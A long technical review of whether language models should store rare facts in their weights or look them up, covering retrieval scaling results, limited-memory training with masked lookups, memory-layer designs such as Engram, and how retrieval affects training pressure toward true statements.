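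A model can see a fact in training without storing it, however, and small models store few facts after a single reading. The result would look the same whether the models had stored the facts but could not recall them or had never stored them. Either way, a page remains useful for retrieval after training, so a developer can both train on it and put it in the retrieval store.

### Whether a small model can use a large library

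Raising the probability of the right answer changes the model's choice only if the right answer becomes more probable than every wrong one. Singh and colleagues refitted the law to error rates on six multiple-choice tests, and both δ and ζ were negative on all six. By this measure, retrieval helped larger and more heavily trained models more.

The reversal appeared when the measure compared the right answer with the other options. Suppose the question is "What is the main pigment in photosynthesis?" and the retrieved passage is about plants in general. In a small model, the passage might triple the probabilities of both "chlorophyll" and "carotene", leaving their order unchanged. A larger model may have enough stored knowledge to tell them apart using the passage.

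These six tests cover science and common sense, and many of their questions require more than finding a sentence that states the answer. For rare facts, it remains unclear how the gain in accuracy depends on model size, because the results on SimpleQA and Natural Questions varied too little to fit. Maekawa and colleagues found that small models do well when a passage states the answer. A small model with a large library is therefore most promising for facts that are written down plainly and that a search can find, and least promising when the best available passage is only related to the question.

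The saving also depends on what counts as part of the system. Singh and colleagues used a retriever with 8 billion parameters, so their smallest model relied on a network more than 250 times its size to find passages. Preparing the largest store for that model took almost 12 times as much computation as training the model itself. For the 3-billion-parameter model, preparing the store took about a quarter as much computation as training. BM25 avoids this computation because it needs no neural network.

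Reading the passages also takes computation. Five passages add about 4,000 tokens to the model's input, compared with 128 for a typical question. Singh and colleagues estimate that a one-billion-parameter model needs about 10 trillion operations to process them. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 40-billion-parameter model could read the question alone with the same amount of computation. By their figures, after about 50 million questions, retrieval would have used as much computation as training the one-billion-parameter model.

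Retrieval therefore saves memory more reliably than it saves computation. A 20-billion-token store and its index need at most about 84 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

### What a model has to know to look something up

The network that Houliston and colleagues construct can answer questions about people without any other knowledge of the world, because the questions match the database exactly. Ordinary questions don't match a database this way, so a model has to interpret the question, choose search terms, recognize a relevant page and interpret it. These steps take background knowledge, so a model that stores too few facts may be unable to look others up.

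Stored knowledge helps a model search. Singh and colleagues found that retrieval improved SimpleQA scores more when the search query included the correct answer than when it contained only the question. A model that needs to look up the answer can't do this, but if it partly remembers the answer, it can include a good guess.

Knowledge also helps a model choose between passages and between numbers on a page. One model was asked how old a person has to be to buy a BB gun. The retrieved text gave age limits of 18 and, for handguns, 21. The model changed its answer from 5 to 18, but to choose reliably between the two limits, it would need to know that a BB gun is not usually classed as a handgun.

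Using a tool also requires knowledge. Hao, Jin and colleagues found in *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling via Experiential Knowledge Integration* that models often fail at multi-step tasks because they know too little about their tools. Knowledge from specific cases helped reliably, while more abstract knowledge about users' intentions helped only a little.

On most tests, retrieval reduced perplexity more in lightly trained models, so the fitted law does not support the idea that a model must reach the break-even point of five training tokens per parameter before it knows enough to use documents. Below that point, text is better used for further training than for retrieval. The accuracy results are better evidence that background knowledge matters, because retrieval improved accuracy more in the more heavily trained models.

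Most of this background is common knowledge, such as what a handgun is, and would stay in the weights under the proposal anyway. The need for it therefore limits how small the model can be, but it is a weak reason to store a rare fact like the founding year of a minor journal.

Retrieval is harder in specialist subjects because the background knowledge is often rare too. To judge whether a paper answers a question about an obscure enzyme, a model may need several other facts that few documents state. It could look those up first, but if each search succeeds 90% of the time, three in a row all succeed only about 73% of the time.

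### The "cognitive core"

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed leaving much more than rare facts out of the weights. In a June 2025 post quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he describes a "cognitive core" of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025) adds that the core would run constantly on every personal computer.

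In a 2024 post reproduced by Simon Willison, Karpathy compares a language model's training objective to a closed-book exam on reciting arbitrary passages of the internet. He argues that a model must memorize a great deal of detail to do well, though much of it is useless for solving problems.

Training a small model only on demonstrations of thinking is difficult because they are, in Karpathy's word, "entangled" with knowledge in the training text. Karpathy says models have to become larger before they can become smaller, because large models can help rewrite the training text into better forms for smaller models to learn from.

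Karpathy also argued, in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that a poor memory can be an advantage, because people who cannot memorize everything they read have to find general patterns. According to a summary by Global Advisors, he thinks a model with less memory would similarly have to look facts up while keeping its methods of reasoning. Such a model could have a billion parameters or even fewer, according to the same summary.

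Some evidence on storage supports this proposal. General skills have improved quickly in models of the same size, but Li found almost no improvement in their knowledge of obscure facts, so skills and obscure facts are at least partly separable. Lu and colleagues found that the two compete for capacity, so removing facts could make room for skills.

Sean Goedecke doubts that the separation can go as far as Karpathy hopes. Models learn techniques from worked examples, and if a skill depends on remembering those examples, removing them could remove the skill. The results on tool use offer some support for this, since knowledge from specific cases helped more than abstract knowledge.

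Goedecke also points to research by Anthropic on patterns of activity inside models. A question about dogs activates only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model also has patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" and "pet". A small model may not have room for these concepts even if it stores few facts, which would limit its reasoning if good reasoning depends on them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, rejects the idea that knowledge gets in the way of thinking. Mowshowitz argues that an equally intelligent person who knew far less would have much worse judgment, and gives young people as an example.

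Both writers object to losing broad knowledge and familiar examples, which the more modest proposal would keep. Their objections are much weaker against leaving out birthdays and registration numbers. But even if a model left out only facts like these, it is uncertain whether it would use the freed capacity well. Houliston and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to query instead of memorizing, but those networks only answered questions about invented people. A direct test would compare two models of the same size trained on the same ordinary text, only one of which was rewarded for memorizing the facts.

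## Training models to leave facts out of their weights

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, came close to running that test on a small scale. They trained pairs of models on the same Wikipedia text, one in the usual way and the other with a database where it could look up names, dates and places. The second model's training loss excluded the values it looked up. The researchers call this kind of model an LMLM, which first stood for "large memory language model" and later for "limited memory language model".

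### How LMLM works

The method starts by marking the facts in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked facts as lookups in a small sample of passages, writing each fact as an entity, a relation and a value. GPT-4o had access to each full passage, so some of its lookups relied on information that a model writing from left to right would not have yet. To remove these, Zhao and colleagues briefly trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the sample and discarded the lookups that were hardest for it to predict. They then trained another copy of Llama on the cleaned sample and used it to mark about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

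The marked facts became a database of 54.6 million triples about 9.5 million entities. The researchers also wrote each lookup into the text, just before the value. An annotated sentence looks like this, with braces standing in for the special markers:

> Napoleon was born on {look up: Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769} August 15, 1769.

The date appears twice. Training masks the copy inside the braces, which the database will supply, so failing to predict it doesn't increase the loss. The second copy does count toward the loss, but by then the date is in the model's input and the model only has to repeat it. Storing the date in the weights would therefore barely reduce the loss, however often the fact came up. (Masking also removes some of the training signal that favors true dates over false ones, which is a separate issue from capacity.) The loss still includes "Napoleon" and "Birth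 Date" inside the braces, which teaches the model when to query the database and what to look up.

When the finished model generates a lookup, software converts the query to an embedding, finds the most similar triple and inserts its value, or "unknown" if no triple is similar enough. The matching has to be loose because the annotating model made up relation names freely, and the database contains 8.5 million of them.

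### Accuracy with and without the database

The models had 124 million to 382 million parameters and were trained on eight passes through the text. The main test, FActScore, splits a generated biography into single claims and measures the share that a trusted source supports. The ordinary 382-million-parameter model scored 14.0, the LMLM of the same size scored 31.9, and Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0. The two smaller models made about the same number of claims per biography, so the LMLM did not score higher by writing less.

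The comparison with Llama 2 favors the LMLM because its training text and database both came from Wikipedia, a good source for biographies. Zhao and colleagues also raised the probability of the lookup markers during this test to make the model more likely to use the database.

One of the biographies was of Ko Itakura, a Japanese footballer. The ordinary model with 176 million parameters instead described an ancient settlement in Shimane Prefecture. The LMLM of the same size looked up Itakura's position, national team and date of birth. When it tried to look up the date he joined a club, the database returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, and the model wrote "July 30, 2015", which the lookup didn't support. A model trained this way can still make up a value when a lookup goes wrong.

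On Wikipedia text that neither kind of model had been trained on, the LMLMs had lower perplexity at every size, by about 2 points on average when they generated their own queries. Some reduction is expected because the database supplies many of the values. But perplexity was still lower when the researchers counted the query tokens against the LMLMs, so looking a fact up took less information than predicting it. The researchers fixed where lookups occurred, so this test does not show whether a model can identify when a lookup is needed.

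Turning off the database shows how much the weights hold. The largest LMLM's score fell from 31.9 to 12.8 on FActScore. On T-REx, where models complete sentences like "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" (actor), it fell from 58.1% to 38.5%, while the ordinary model scored 52.0%. The LMLM had evidently stored less than the ordinary model, but it could still complete more than a third of the sentences. Some of these completions were probably guesses, and others may rest on facts that the annotating model had missed. The test could also underestimate what the weights hold, because the LMLM had always seen a lookup before a marked value in training and had little practice at writing such values without a lookup.

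### Deleting a fact

If a fact is stored only in the database, deleting its entry should remove the model's access to it. Zhao and colleagues tried this on TOFU, a test with 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to use lookups, put facts about the authors in its database, and then deleted the entries needed to answer 5% of the questions. On those questions, a statistical test could no longer distinguish the model from one that had never learned the deleted facts. The model's other answers did not get worse, as they did with NPO, a method that removes facts by further training.

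The authors are fictional, so Llama could not have learned about them during its original training. But deleting a database entry about a real person such as Napoleon would leave whatever Llama's weights already held about him. Cleanly deleting real facts requires a model trained with masking from the start, and even the LMLMs trained that way kept some facts.

### From Wikipedia to the web

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, extends the method beyond Wikipedia. The model searches with its internal state, a list of numbers, instead of writing out an entity and a relation, so a fact no longer has to fit the form of a triple. The group trained a model with 360 million parameters on 90 billion tokens of web text and built databases of up to 2.2 billion entries.

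They also rebuilt the original LMLM with better annotation. The earlier version cut off every article after 1,024 tokens, which discarded about half of Wikipedia's text. The rebuilt 360-million-parameter version kept the improvement on biographies (from 10.0 to 22.9), but the improvement on T-REx shrank from 6 points to 1. The original test had forced a lookup at the missing word, which may explain part of the difference.

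The new model did much better than an ordinary model trained on the same web text, especially on rare facts. On PopQA questions about subjects with fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month, it scored 50.6%, compared with 18.9% for the ordinary model. On SimpleQA Verified, it scored 21.7%, compared with 1.3%. That is about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those two much larger models had no database or search, so the result is better evidence for the value of looking facts up than for the quality of the model itself.

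Most of the remaining errors came from the lookup. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA answers, of which 45 were wrong. In 32 cases the database returned the wrong value, in 12 the model never looked up the right one, and in only one case the model failed to use a correct value. For a question about who directed the film *The Photo*, the lookup returned a cinematographer, apparently because of the word "photo". For a question about who wrote the screenplay of *Mary's Ankle*, the model looked up the film's year, genre and director, but not its screenwriter.

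The annotations are another source of error. A check of 790 marked facts found that 24% had a problem, such as a span that was too short or a question that didn't match its answer. The annotating models missed only 19 of 723 facts, but they masked a good deal of text that contained no new fact.

### The comparison with ordinary retrieval

Zhao and colleagues also compared a 355-million-parameter LMLM with a model of the same size that was given four Wikipedia passages in its input. The LMLM scored higher on FActScore (23.9 against 20.1), but the model given passages scored much higher on T-REx (75.8% against 58.7%).

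This comparison has a faulty baseline. The model labeled "standard" scored 15.2 and 28.4% without retrieval, exactly the scores of OpenAI's published GPT-2. The ordinary model that the researchers trained on the same text as the LMLM scored 14.4 and 44.9%. The researchers confirm in an appendix that they added retrieval to OpenAI's model, so the two systems differ in their training text as well as in how they look things up.

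Feldman and colleagues avoided this problem by adding retrieval to their own ordinary model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models with 360 million parameters, all trained on the same web text:

| Model | PopQA, rare subjects | SimpleQA Verified | TriviaQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.9 | 1.3 | 18.6 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary with retrieval | 33.9 | 15.3 | 42.5 | 86.4 |
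| Co-LMLM, database off | 17.3 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM | 50.6 | 21.7 | 36.9 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with retrieval | 51.8 | 27.8 | 48.8 | 86.5 |

Retrieval still scores higher on TriviaQA and much higher on T-REx. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it does so well on T-REx because the test overlaps with Wikipedia, so a search can often find the missing words verbatim. Co-LMLM does better on the two tests with the most obscure questions, perhaps because its database returns a short value, while a small model given four passages has to find the answer in several hundred words. Using both methods gave the highest score on every test.

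With the database off, Co-LMLM scored half as high as the ordinary model on TriviaQA, which has many questions about well-known subjects. On rare subjects the two scored almost the same, because the ordinary model had stored few of those facts. The annotating models mark facts for masking regardless of how common they are, so this kind of training mainly excludes common facts, which the proposal would keep in the weights.

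### Fitting a finished model to an existing database

LMLM and its successor require training a new model, and their databases are built from that model's training text. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) started with an already trained model and an existing database. Their main example was YAGO, which contains 109 million facts. They sampled facts covering 99 relations and had GPT-5 mini turn them into about 37,000 paragraphs containing database lookups. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the paragraphs, again leaving the returned values out of the loss. In a tenth of the lookups, they replaced the value with a failure marker so that the models also learned to answer from their weights when a lookup failed.

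On PopQA's rare subjects, accuracy rose from 16% to 79% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 27% to 81% for the 8-billion-parameter model. With the database, model size hardly mattered. The conditions were close to ideal, though, because PopQA and YAGO both draw on Wikidata, and the researchers had replaced ambiguous names in the questions with Wikipedia article titles. The system also adds a short description of the subject to the question. Without this description, the smallest model's accuracy fell to 56%. The description can contain the answer, such as a person's occupation.

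The smallest model scored 54% on PopQA when all of the subject's database entries were placed in the input, which is closer to ordinary retrieval. On biographies, this simpler method scored slightly higher than KARLA at three of the four model sizes, although the paper's text describes KARLA as better on both tests.

KARLA did have a clear advantage when facts changed. Crespin and colleagues replaced the facts about 400 entities with those of others of the same type, as if Paris had London's population. Without further training, KARLA answered with the new value 96% of the time, compared with 87% for the model that had the changed entries in its input.

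Qwen3 had already learned its facts, so KARLA adds another source of facts without removing the ones stored in Qwen3's weights. Crespin and colleagues describe retrieval and stored knowledge as "entangled rather than substitutable", because a model needs background knowledge to write a useful lookup.

### Memories made of trained parameters

Two other designs move facts out of the main part of the network into a separate memory, but that memory is also made of trained parameters.

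In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2026) grouped 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 clusters, split each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeated the split twice more, for four levels in all. Most of their models used the first three levels, with a separate block of parameters for each cluster. Given a question, the system finds the closest cluster at each level and attaches those clusters' blocks to the main model, called the anchor. For example, an anchor with 1.4 billion parameters uses 153 million more from a bank of 21 billion. In training, a document changes only the anchor and the blocks for its own topic, so text about football cannot overwrite what a chemistry block has learned. Such overwriting is one way ordinary models lose rare facts.

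The researchers tested this on the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. For the least-mentioned fifth of elements in the training text, about 24 of them, the anchor's accuracy was 17% without the memory and 83% with it. The model with memory had also trained on twice as much text, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement. Doubling the training of a smaller, 410-million-parameter anchor without a memory raised its average score on seven tests of specific knowledge from 40.9% to only 41.1%. The same training with a memory raised it to 45.9%.

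This memory can also be combined with document retrieval. In a separate comparison on the same kind of test, the smaller anchor scored 38.5% by itself, 41.6% with Wikipedia retrieval, 44.5% with the memory and 45.7% with both.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's Engram, a large lookup table inside the network. At two of the model's layers, a fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers in the table. Each row is a list of numbers learned in training. The model then uses the context to compute a gate between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the retrieved rows to use. The gate's value rises at the end of familiar phrases such as "Alexander the Great". An ordinary model can take six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one particular person, and the table is meant to save some of that work.

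Cheng and colleagues tested Engram in a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. They removed 17 of the 72 experts in each layer and used the freed parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter table. Both versions had 26.7 billion parameters in total and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 48.8% to 50.7%, but on PopQA, where most subjects are obscure, it rose only from 19.2% to 19.4%. This is probably because a key of two or three tokens can identify a common phrase, but not both a minor journal and the question of when it was founded.

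Turning off the table cut the model's TriviaQA score to 29% of its former value, while its reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93% of theirs. The model had never trained without the table, so these figures exaggerate its dependence on the table. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the model's factual knowledge was stored there.

The design is already in models that people use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an architecture that includes Engram, and according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), Engram is in the same two layers as in the experiment. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar table, according to *NGM* (2026). When Cheng and colleagues presented the work at a conference in July 2026, they called the table Deep Sparse Embedding.

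Neither memory stores documents, so nobody can read an entry, check its source or edit its text. Pouransari and colleagues could make a model forget many atomic numbers by blocking the best-matching sixteenth of its memory, which reduced accuracy from 70% to 20%, but this is far cruder than deleting one line from a database. The facts also still take up space. The bank for Apple's largest model occupies 42 gigabytes, twice as much as the Wikipedia document store in the retrieval comparison. These designs are closer to a larger model whose parameters can mostly sit in slower, cheaper memory until they are needed than to a model that reads documents.

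### Whether general ability improved

Leaving facts out of a model's weights might free storage for better uses, or free computation that would have gone into recalling those facts. Storage and computation are separate resources. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), running text through the same layers four times instead of once did not increase the number of facts a model could store.

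Engram provides the strongest evidence of a general improvement. With the same total parameters and computation per token, the model with the table scored 55.9% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, compared with 50.9% for the model without it. On a mathematics test, the scores were 30.7% and 28.3%. These gains are larger than the one on TriviaQA and probably come from saved computation. Cheng and colleagues compared the two models' internal states and found that layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled layer 12 of the one without it, which suggests that the table replaced the computation of several early layers.

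Engram's training leaves no facts out of the loss, and its score on PopQA barely changed. Its success is therefore evidence for storing common phrases separately, and has little bearing on rare facts. The best results came from giving Engram's table 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token and leaving the rest to the experts. Giving the table much more made the model worse.

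Pouransari and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence that a memory bank frees capacity in the anchor model. They compared an anchor trained with a bank to an ordinary model, each with 410 million parameters and equal training. On six tests of reading and common knowledge, the anchor scored 55.5% with the bank disconnected, and the ordinary model scored 53.2%. However, the anchor used an extra block of 50 million parameters in place of the bank. Judging by how scores rose between their 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models, a block of this size might account for 0.8 of the 2.3 points. The anchor also did no worse than the ordinary model on tests of specific knowledge (41.8% against 41.1%), so there is little sign that it stored fewer facts. The researchers leave improvements in reasoning to future work.

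KARLA did not test general ability, but it found that its models became worse at predicting plain text without lookups than models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same paragraphs.

Models trained with masking from the start had about the same general ability as ordinary models. Zhao and colleagues' largest LMLM averaged 37.8% on five tests of common sense and elementary science, and the ordinary model averaged 37.7%. Random guessing would score 30.7%, so neither model showed much ability for masking to affect. Feldman and colleagues' web-trained models are a better test because they scored well above chance, at 55.1% with masking and 55.0% without. Among their models trained only on Wikipedia, the one with masking scored slightly lower (40.6% against 41.8%).

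One explanation is that masking freed very little room, because a small model trained in the ordinary way stores few rare facts. Zhao and colleagues' models read each article only eight times, while Lu and colleagues' models needed about 35 passes to memorize facts reliably. Masking would free more room in larger models, which store many more facts, but nobody in these studies trained a larger model with masking.

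Masking might also protect a model's recall of other facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, facts that were too rare to learn crowded out others. If the same happens in web text, leaving the rare facts out of the loss might prevent it. Testing this would require masking only the rare facts and then measuring the model's recall of the common ones.

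## What still pushes the weights toward truth when facts are looked up

Log loss rewards a model for predicting text, so training makes a true statement more probable than a false one only to the extent that the text favors the true one. This push on the weights becomes much weaker when a document supplies the fact.

### The size of the push

If a journal could have been founded in any of 500 years, a model with no specific information about the journal gives each year a probability of 0.002. Its loss on the correct year is then −log₂(0.002), or about 9 bits. If the model's input includes a page that states the year, and the model copies the year with 99% probability, the loss falls to −log₂(0.99), or about 0.014 bits.

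The change that training makes to the weights depends on the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in the model. Before a network produces probabilities, it computes a raw score z for each candidate and converts the scores with the formula

p(i) = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

With natural logarithms, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct year's score is p − 1. Training therefore pushes that score up with strength 1 − p and pushes the wrong years' scores down with the same total strength.

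| | Probability of the correct year | Loss | Push on the correct year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.002 | 9 bits | 0.998 |
| Document in the input | 0.99 | 0.014 bits | 0.01 |
| Value masked from the loss | any | not counted | 0 |

The document makes the push toward truth about a hundred times weaker. It also makes the maximum saving from storing the year about 620 times smaller. A fact that always came with a document would therefore have to appear about 620 times as often as one that came without to get the same space in a full model's weights.

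These figures apply only if the retriever always finds the right page. If the right page is missing a fifth of the time, the average push is 0.2 × 0.998 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 0.21, and nearly all of it comes from the misses. The push also starts at full strength, because an untrained model cannot copy. But the model will probably learn to copy long before it learns most rare facts, because it practices copying on every fact that comes with a document and is pushed toward a particular year only when that year turns up.

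### Adding retrieval late, early, or with masking

Singh and colleagues added retrieval to models that had already been trained, so it could not have reduced the effect of any fact in the training text on the weights.

Retrieval during training weakens the push toward truth. In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) measured its effect on what a model stores. They trained models to fill in blanked-out words in Wikipedia articles. Some of the models also received a paraphrase of the same passage with nothing blanked out, which stood in for a perfect retriever. The researchers then tested the models without paraphrases to see what the weights held. A model with 98 million parameters scored 41.5 out of 100 on T-REx facts if it had trained with paraphrases and 53.6 if it had not. On another set of facts, the scores were 15.8 and 32.1.

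Replacing a quarter of the paraphrases with unrelated text raised the T-REx score to 48.3, and replacing half raised it to 49.1. This fits the calculation, in which even occasional retrieval misses restore much of the push toward truth. But the articles came from the most-visited tenth of Wikipedia, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare facts.

Retrieval weakens the pressure on a model to store facts in its weights, but the model still stores some of what it reads. In *Towards Better Generalization in Open-Domain Question Answering by Mitigating Context Memorization*, Zhang, Reddy and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Atlas to answer questions using the 2017 edition of Wikipedia, then trained it further with the 2018 edition. When they gave it the right passages from 2018, its accuracy was 63.6%, close to the 65.2% of a model trained only with the 2018 edition. But 76.3%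 of its wrong answers matched text in the old edition's passages, compared with 30.2% for the other model. Both rounds of training used the same questions, so the model may have memorized some answers from the questions rather than the documents.

The researchers countered this by penalizing changes during training to the probability the model gave to the retrieved text itself. With ordinary retrieval, the penalty raised accuracy from 59.5% to 61.6% after the change of edition. It made almost no difference when the edition stayed the same.

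Masking removes all of the push on the looked-up value. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on facts about fictional authors, the loss on the values fell quickly under the ordinary objective but stayed high under masking, which suggests that the masked model was not storing them. The unmasked copy of the value after the lookup adds a push of only about 0.01. Facts that the annotating model misses still get the full push.

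### When training favors the document over the weights

A model can lower its loss by storing an answer or by reading it from the input, and the training data affect which it learns to do. According to *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), models learn to use examples in their input when the data contain many rare classes and items come in bursts. In the first experiments, models that learned more from the input learned less in their weights. The same model learned both ways when class frequencies followed a Zipfian pattern, as word frequencies do in language.

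Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, explain this with a model made of two predictors and a gate that picks the more accurate one for each input. One predictor uses only the question and has to learn each answer from repeated examples. With C possible labels, its loss after N examples exceeds the lowest possible loss by about

(C − 1)/2 × ln N / N

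The other predictor copies labels from the examples in the input. It needs no earlier training on the item, but irrelevant examples set a lower limit on its loss. With ten labels and eight examples, one of them irrelevant, this limit is about 0.03. The predictor that stores answers has an excess loss of about 1 after ten examples, 0.03 after a thousand and 0.004 after ten thousand. Storing is therefore better than copying only for items common enough to learn.

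If facts behave like these labels, a model trained with documents would keep common facts in its weights and rely on documents for rare ones, without anyone having to mark which are rare. This is the division the proposal calls for. Repeated passes over the same data would gradually undo it, because each pass adds examples of the rare facts too. Chan and colleagues found the predicted pattern in small networks trained on artificial data and handwritten characters. They also found that fine-tuning Google's Gemini Nano to memorize certain data made it worse at learning from its input.

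The number of different things to learn matters too. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained networks on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. The size of the set determined whether a network memorized the processes or learned to work out a new one from its input.

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, tested the effect of documents more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. They gave each training question eight documents and varied how many came from the question's own field. Models trained with more documents from the question's own field did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse with no documents, and worse again when the documents supported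 a wrong answer.

The training updates suggest why. Attention layers carry information from one part of the input to another, while earlier research associates feed-forward layers with stored facts. Relevant documents shifted the gradient from the feed-forward layers toward the attention layers in 19 of 20 combinations of model and subject. In a further experiment, models trained only in their feed-forward layers kept more of their accuracy without documents, while models trained only in their attention layers were more easily misled by false documents.

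Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that the least information a model must store to reach a given error rate cannot rise when its input gets longer, since the model could ignore the extra text. This shows that a model with more context can store less without making more errors, but not that training will make it do so. When they trained small models on books, closed-book accuracy peaked with inputs of about 2,000 tokens and fell with longer ones. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning results, because long inputs may also be harder to learn from.

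### What copying rewards

Training with lookups still rewards several kinds of knowledge. To form the right query, a model has to know that a person has a birth date and a journal has a founding year. It then has to copy the retrieved value accurately. It also benefits from learning general regularities, such as grammar and the usual order of events, and claims common enough to appear in sentences without a lookup.

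When a model copies a fact from a document, its loss depends on whether the document agrees with the training text, not on whether the fact is true. If both give 1911, the model gets the same low loss whether the journal was founded in 1911 or 1912. If they disagree, the loss can be much higher. Suppose the document gives 1912, the training sentence gives 1911, and the model copies 1912 with 99% confidence, spreading the rest evenly over the other 499 years. Its loss is then about 15.6 bits, compared with 9 bits if it had no document.

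A model trained on many disagreements between the retrieved documents and the text would learn to copy from the documents less confidently. If nothing in the input shows which documents agree with the text, the best confidence is the share that do. But Zhao and colleagues built their database from the training text, so the value in the database nearly always matches the value in the sentence. Their model therefore gets almost no examples that would teach it to be less confident in a value the database returns.

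### Conflicting statements in the training text

Ordinary training might also lead a model to favor the truth, even when half of what it reads is wrong, because correct statements about the same thing agree with each other while mistakes can differ. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on math problems. In the main experiment, each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

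The obvious test is to compare the correct answer with one wrong answer, but this is misleading. Suppose half the pages about a journal say 1911 and the other half are divided equally among ten wrong years. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives 1911 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong year 0.05. It would prefer 1911 in every comparison without having any preference for correct answers as such. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

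share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

A model that reproduces the training frequencies gives correct answers exactly 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave correct answers 59.0%, and 59.4% on a separate set of problems. The first figure would have been 77.6% if the only wrong answer counted had been the one that appeared in training. Smaller models showed no preference for correct answers on the main set of problems, but the measure understates any preference they have because they give some probability to answers that never appeared in training.

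When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the models preferred the correct solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs. The share fell below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, so the models had no real preference. Making the false rule more common than the correct one shifted the preference toward it. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90%. The models did prefer correct answers to one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov cannot explain why.

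The contrast held in models with up to 3 billion parameters. Correct answers got 54% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against a consistent false rule. They got only 43% to 45% when the model could learn to predict which error would appear, although they remained more probable than that error. Krestnikov does not claim to know the mechanism. Both experiments designed to test the idea behind the work, that truth is easier to compress, turned out to measure something else.

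These results come from small models trained on formal mathematics, but they suggest why training pushes only weakly toward the truth about a rare fact to begin with. When a fact is stated only once, no other version contradicts it, so the model gets the lowest loss by learning what the page states, even if the page is wrong. Three pages that copy the same catalogue entry are no better, because they repeat any mistake in the same form.

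Leaving a rare fact to a document gives up little pressure toward truth, because training on the fact mainly pushes the model to agree with the page, and a model that reads the page will usually agree with it anyway. The loss is greater for common facts. Many pages state them, and different pages can make different mistakes, which can give the correct value an advantage in training. The masking methods tested so far exclude common facts from the loss as well, which removes any such advantage.

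### Misconceptions and search

Common misconceptions are frequent and consistent, so this kind of filtering should have little effect on them. Masking doesn't remove them either, because Zhao and colleagues mask names, dates and other values attached to particular entities, and the belief that a broken mirror brings bad luck isn't such a value. These imitative falsehoods therefore stay in the weights, and a system that looks things up has to correct them with what it finds.

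Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this with *WebGPT*, a version of GPT-3 trained to search the web, quote passages and write answers from them. On TruthfulQA, the largest version gave true answers to 75% of the questions and answers that were both true and informative to 54%. The second figure matters because "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative, and GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions when its instructions encouraged caution. WebGPT outperformed GPT-3 on both measures, and the share of its answers that were both true and informative rose with model size, while GPT-3's did not.

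When asked about smashing a mirror, WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself. But when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it quoted an unreliable page and answered that thought can make wishes come true. Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI gave such sources as one reason it did worse than people. They attribute its advantage over GPT-3 to the search engine's filtering and to their instructions to prefer reliable sources. They had also trained it on human ratings, so the documents alone can't explain the improvement.

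Retrieval also helped without human ratings. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) found that RETRO repeated fewer human falsehoods than an ordinary GPT model. The improvement was smaller than on a test of general factual accuracy, and for some questions the retrieved text didn't help.

Better sources can make a model more truthful even if training never checks for truth. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to quote more from high-quality text such as Wikipedia. Its answers to TruthfulQA became noticeably more truthful, though slightly less informative. The training rewarded only quoting, so the gain probably came mostly from the quality of the source and partly from the model declining to answer more often.

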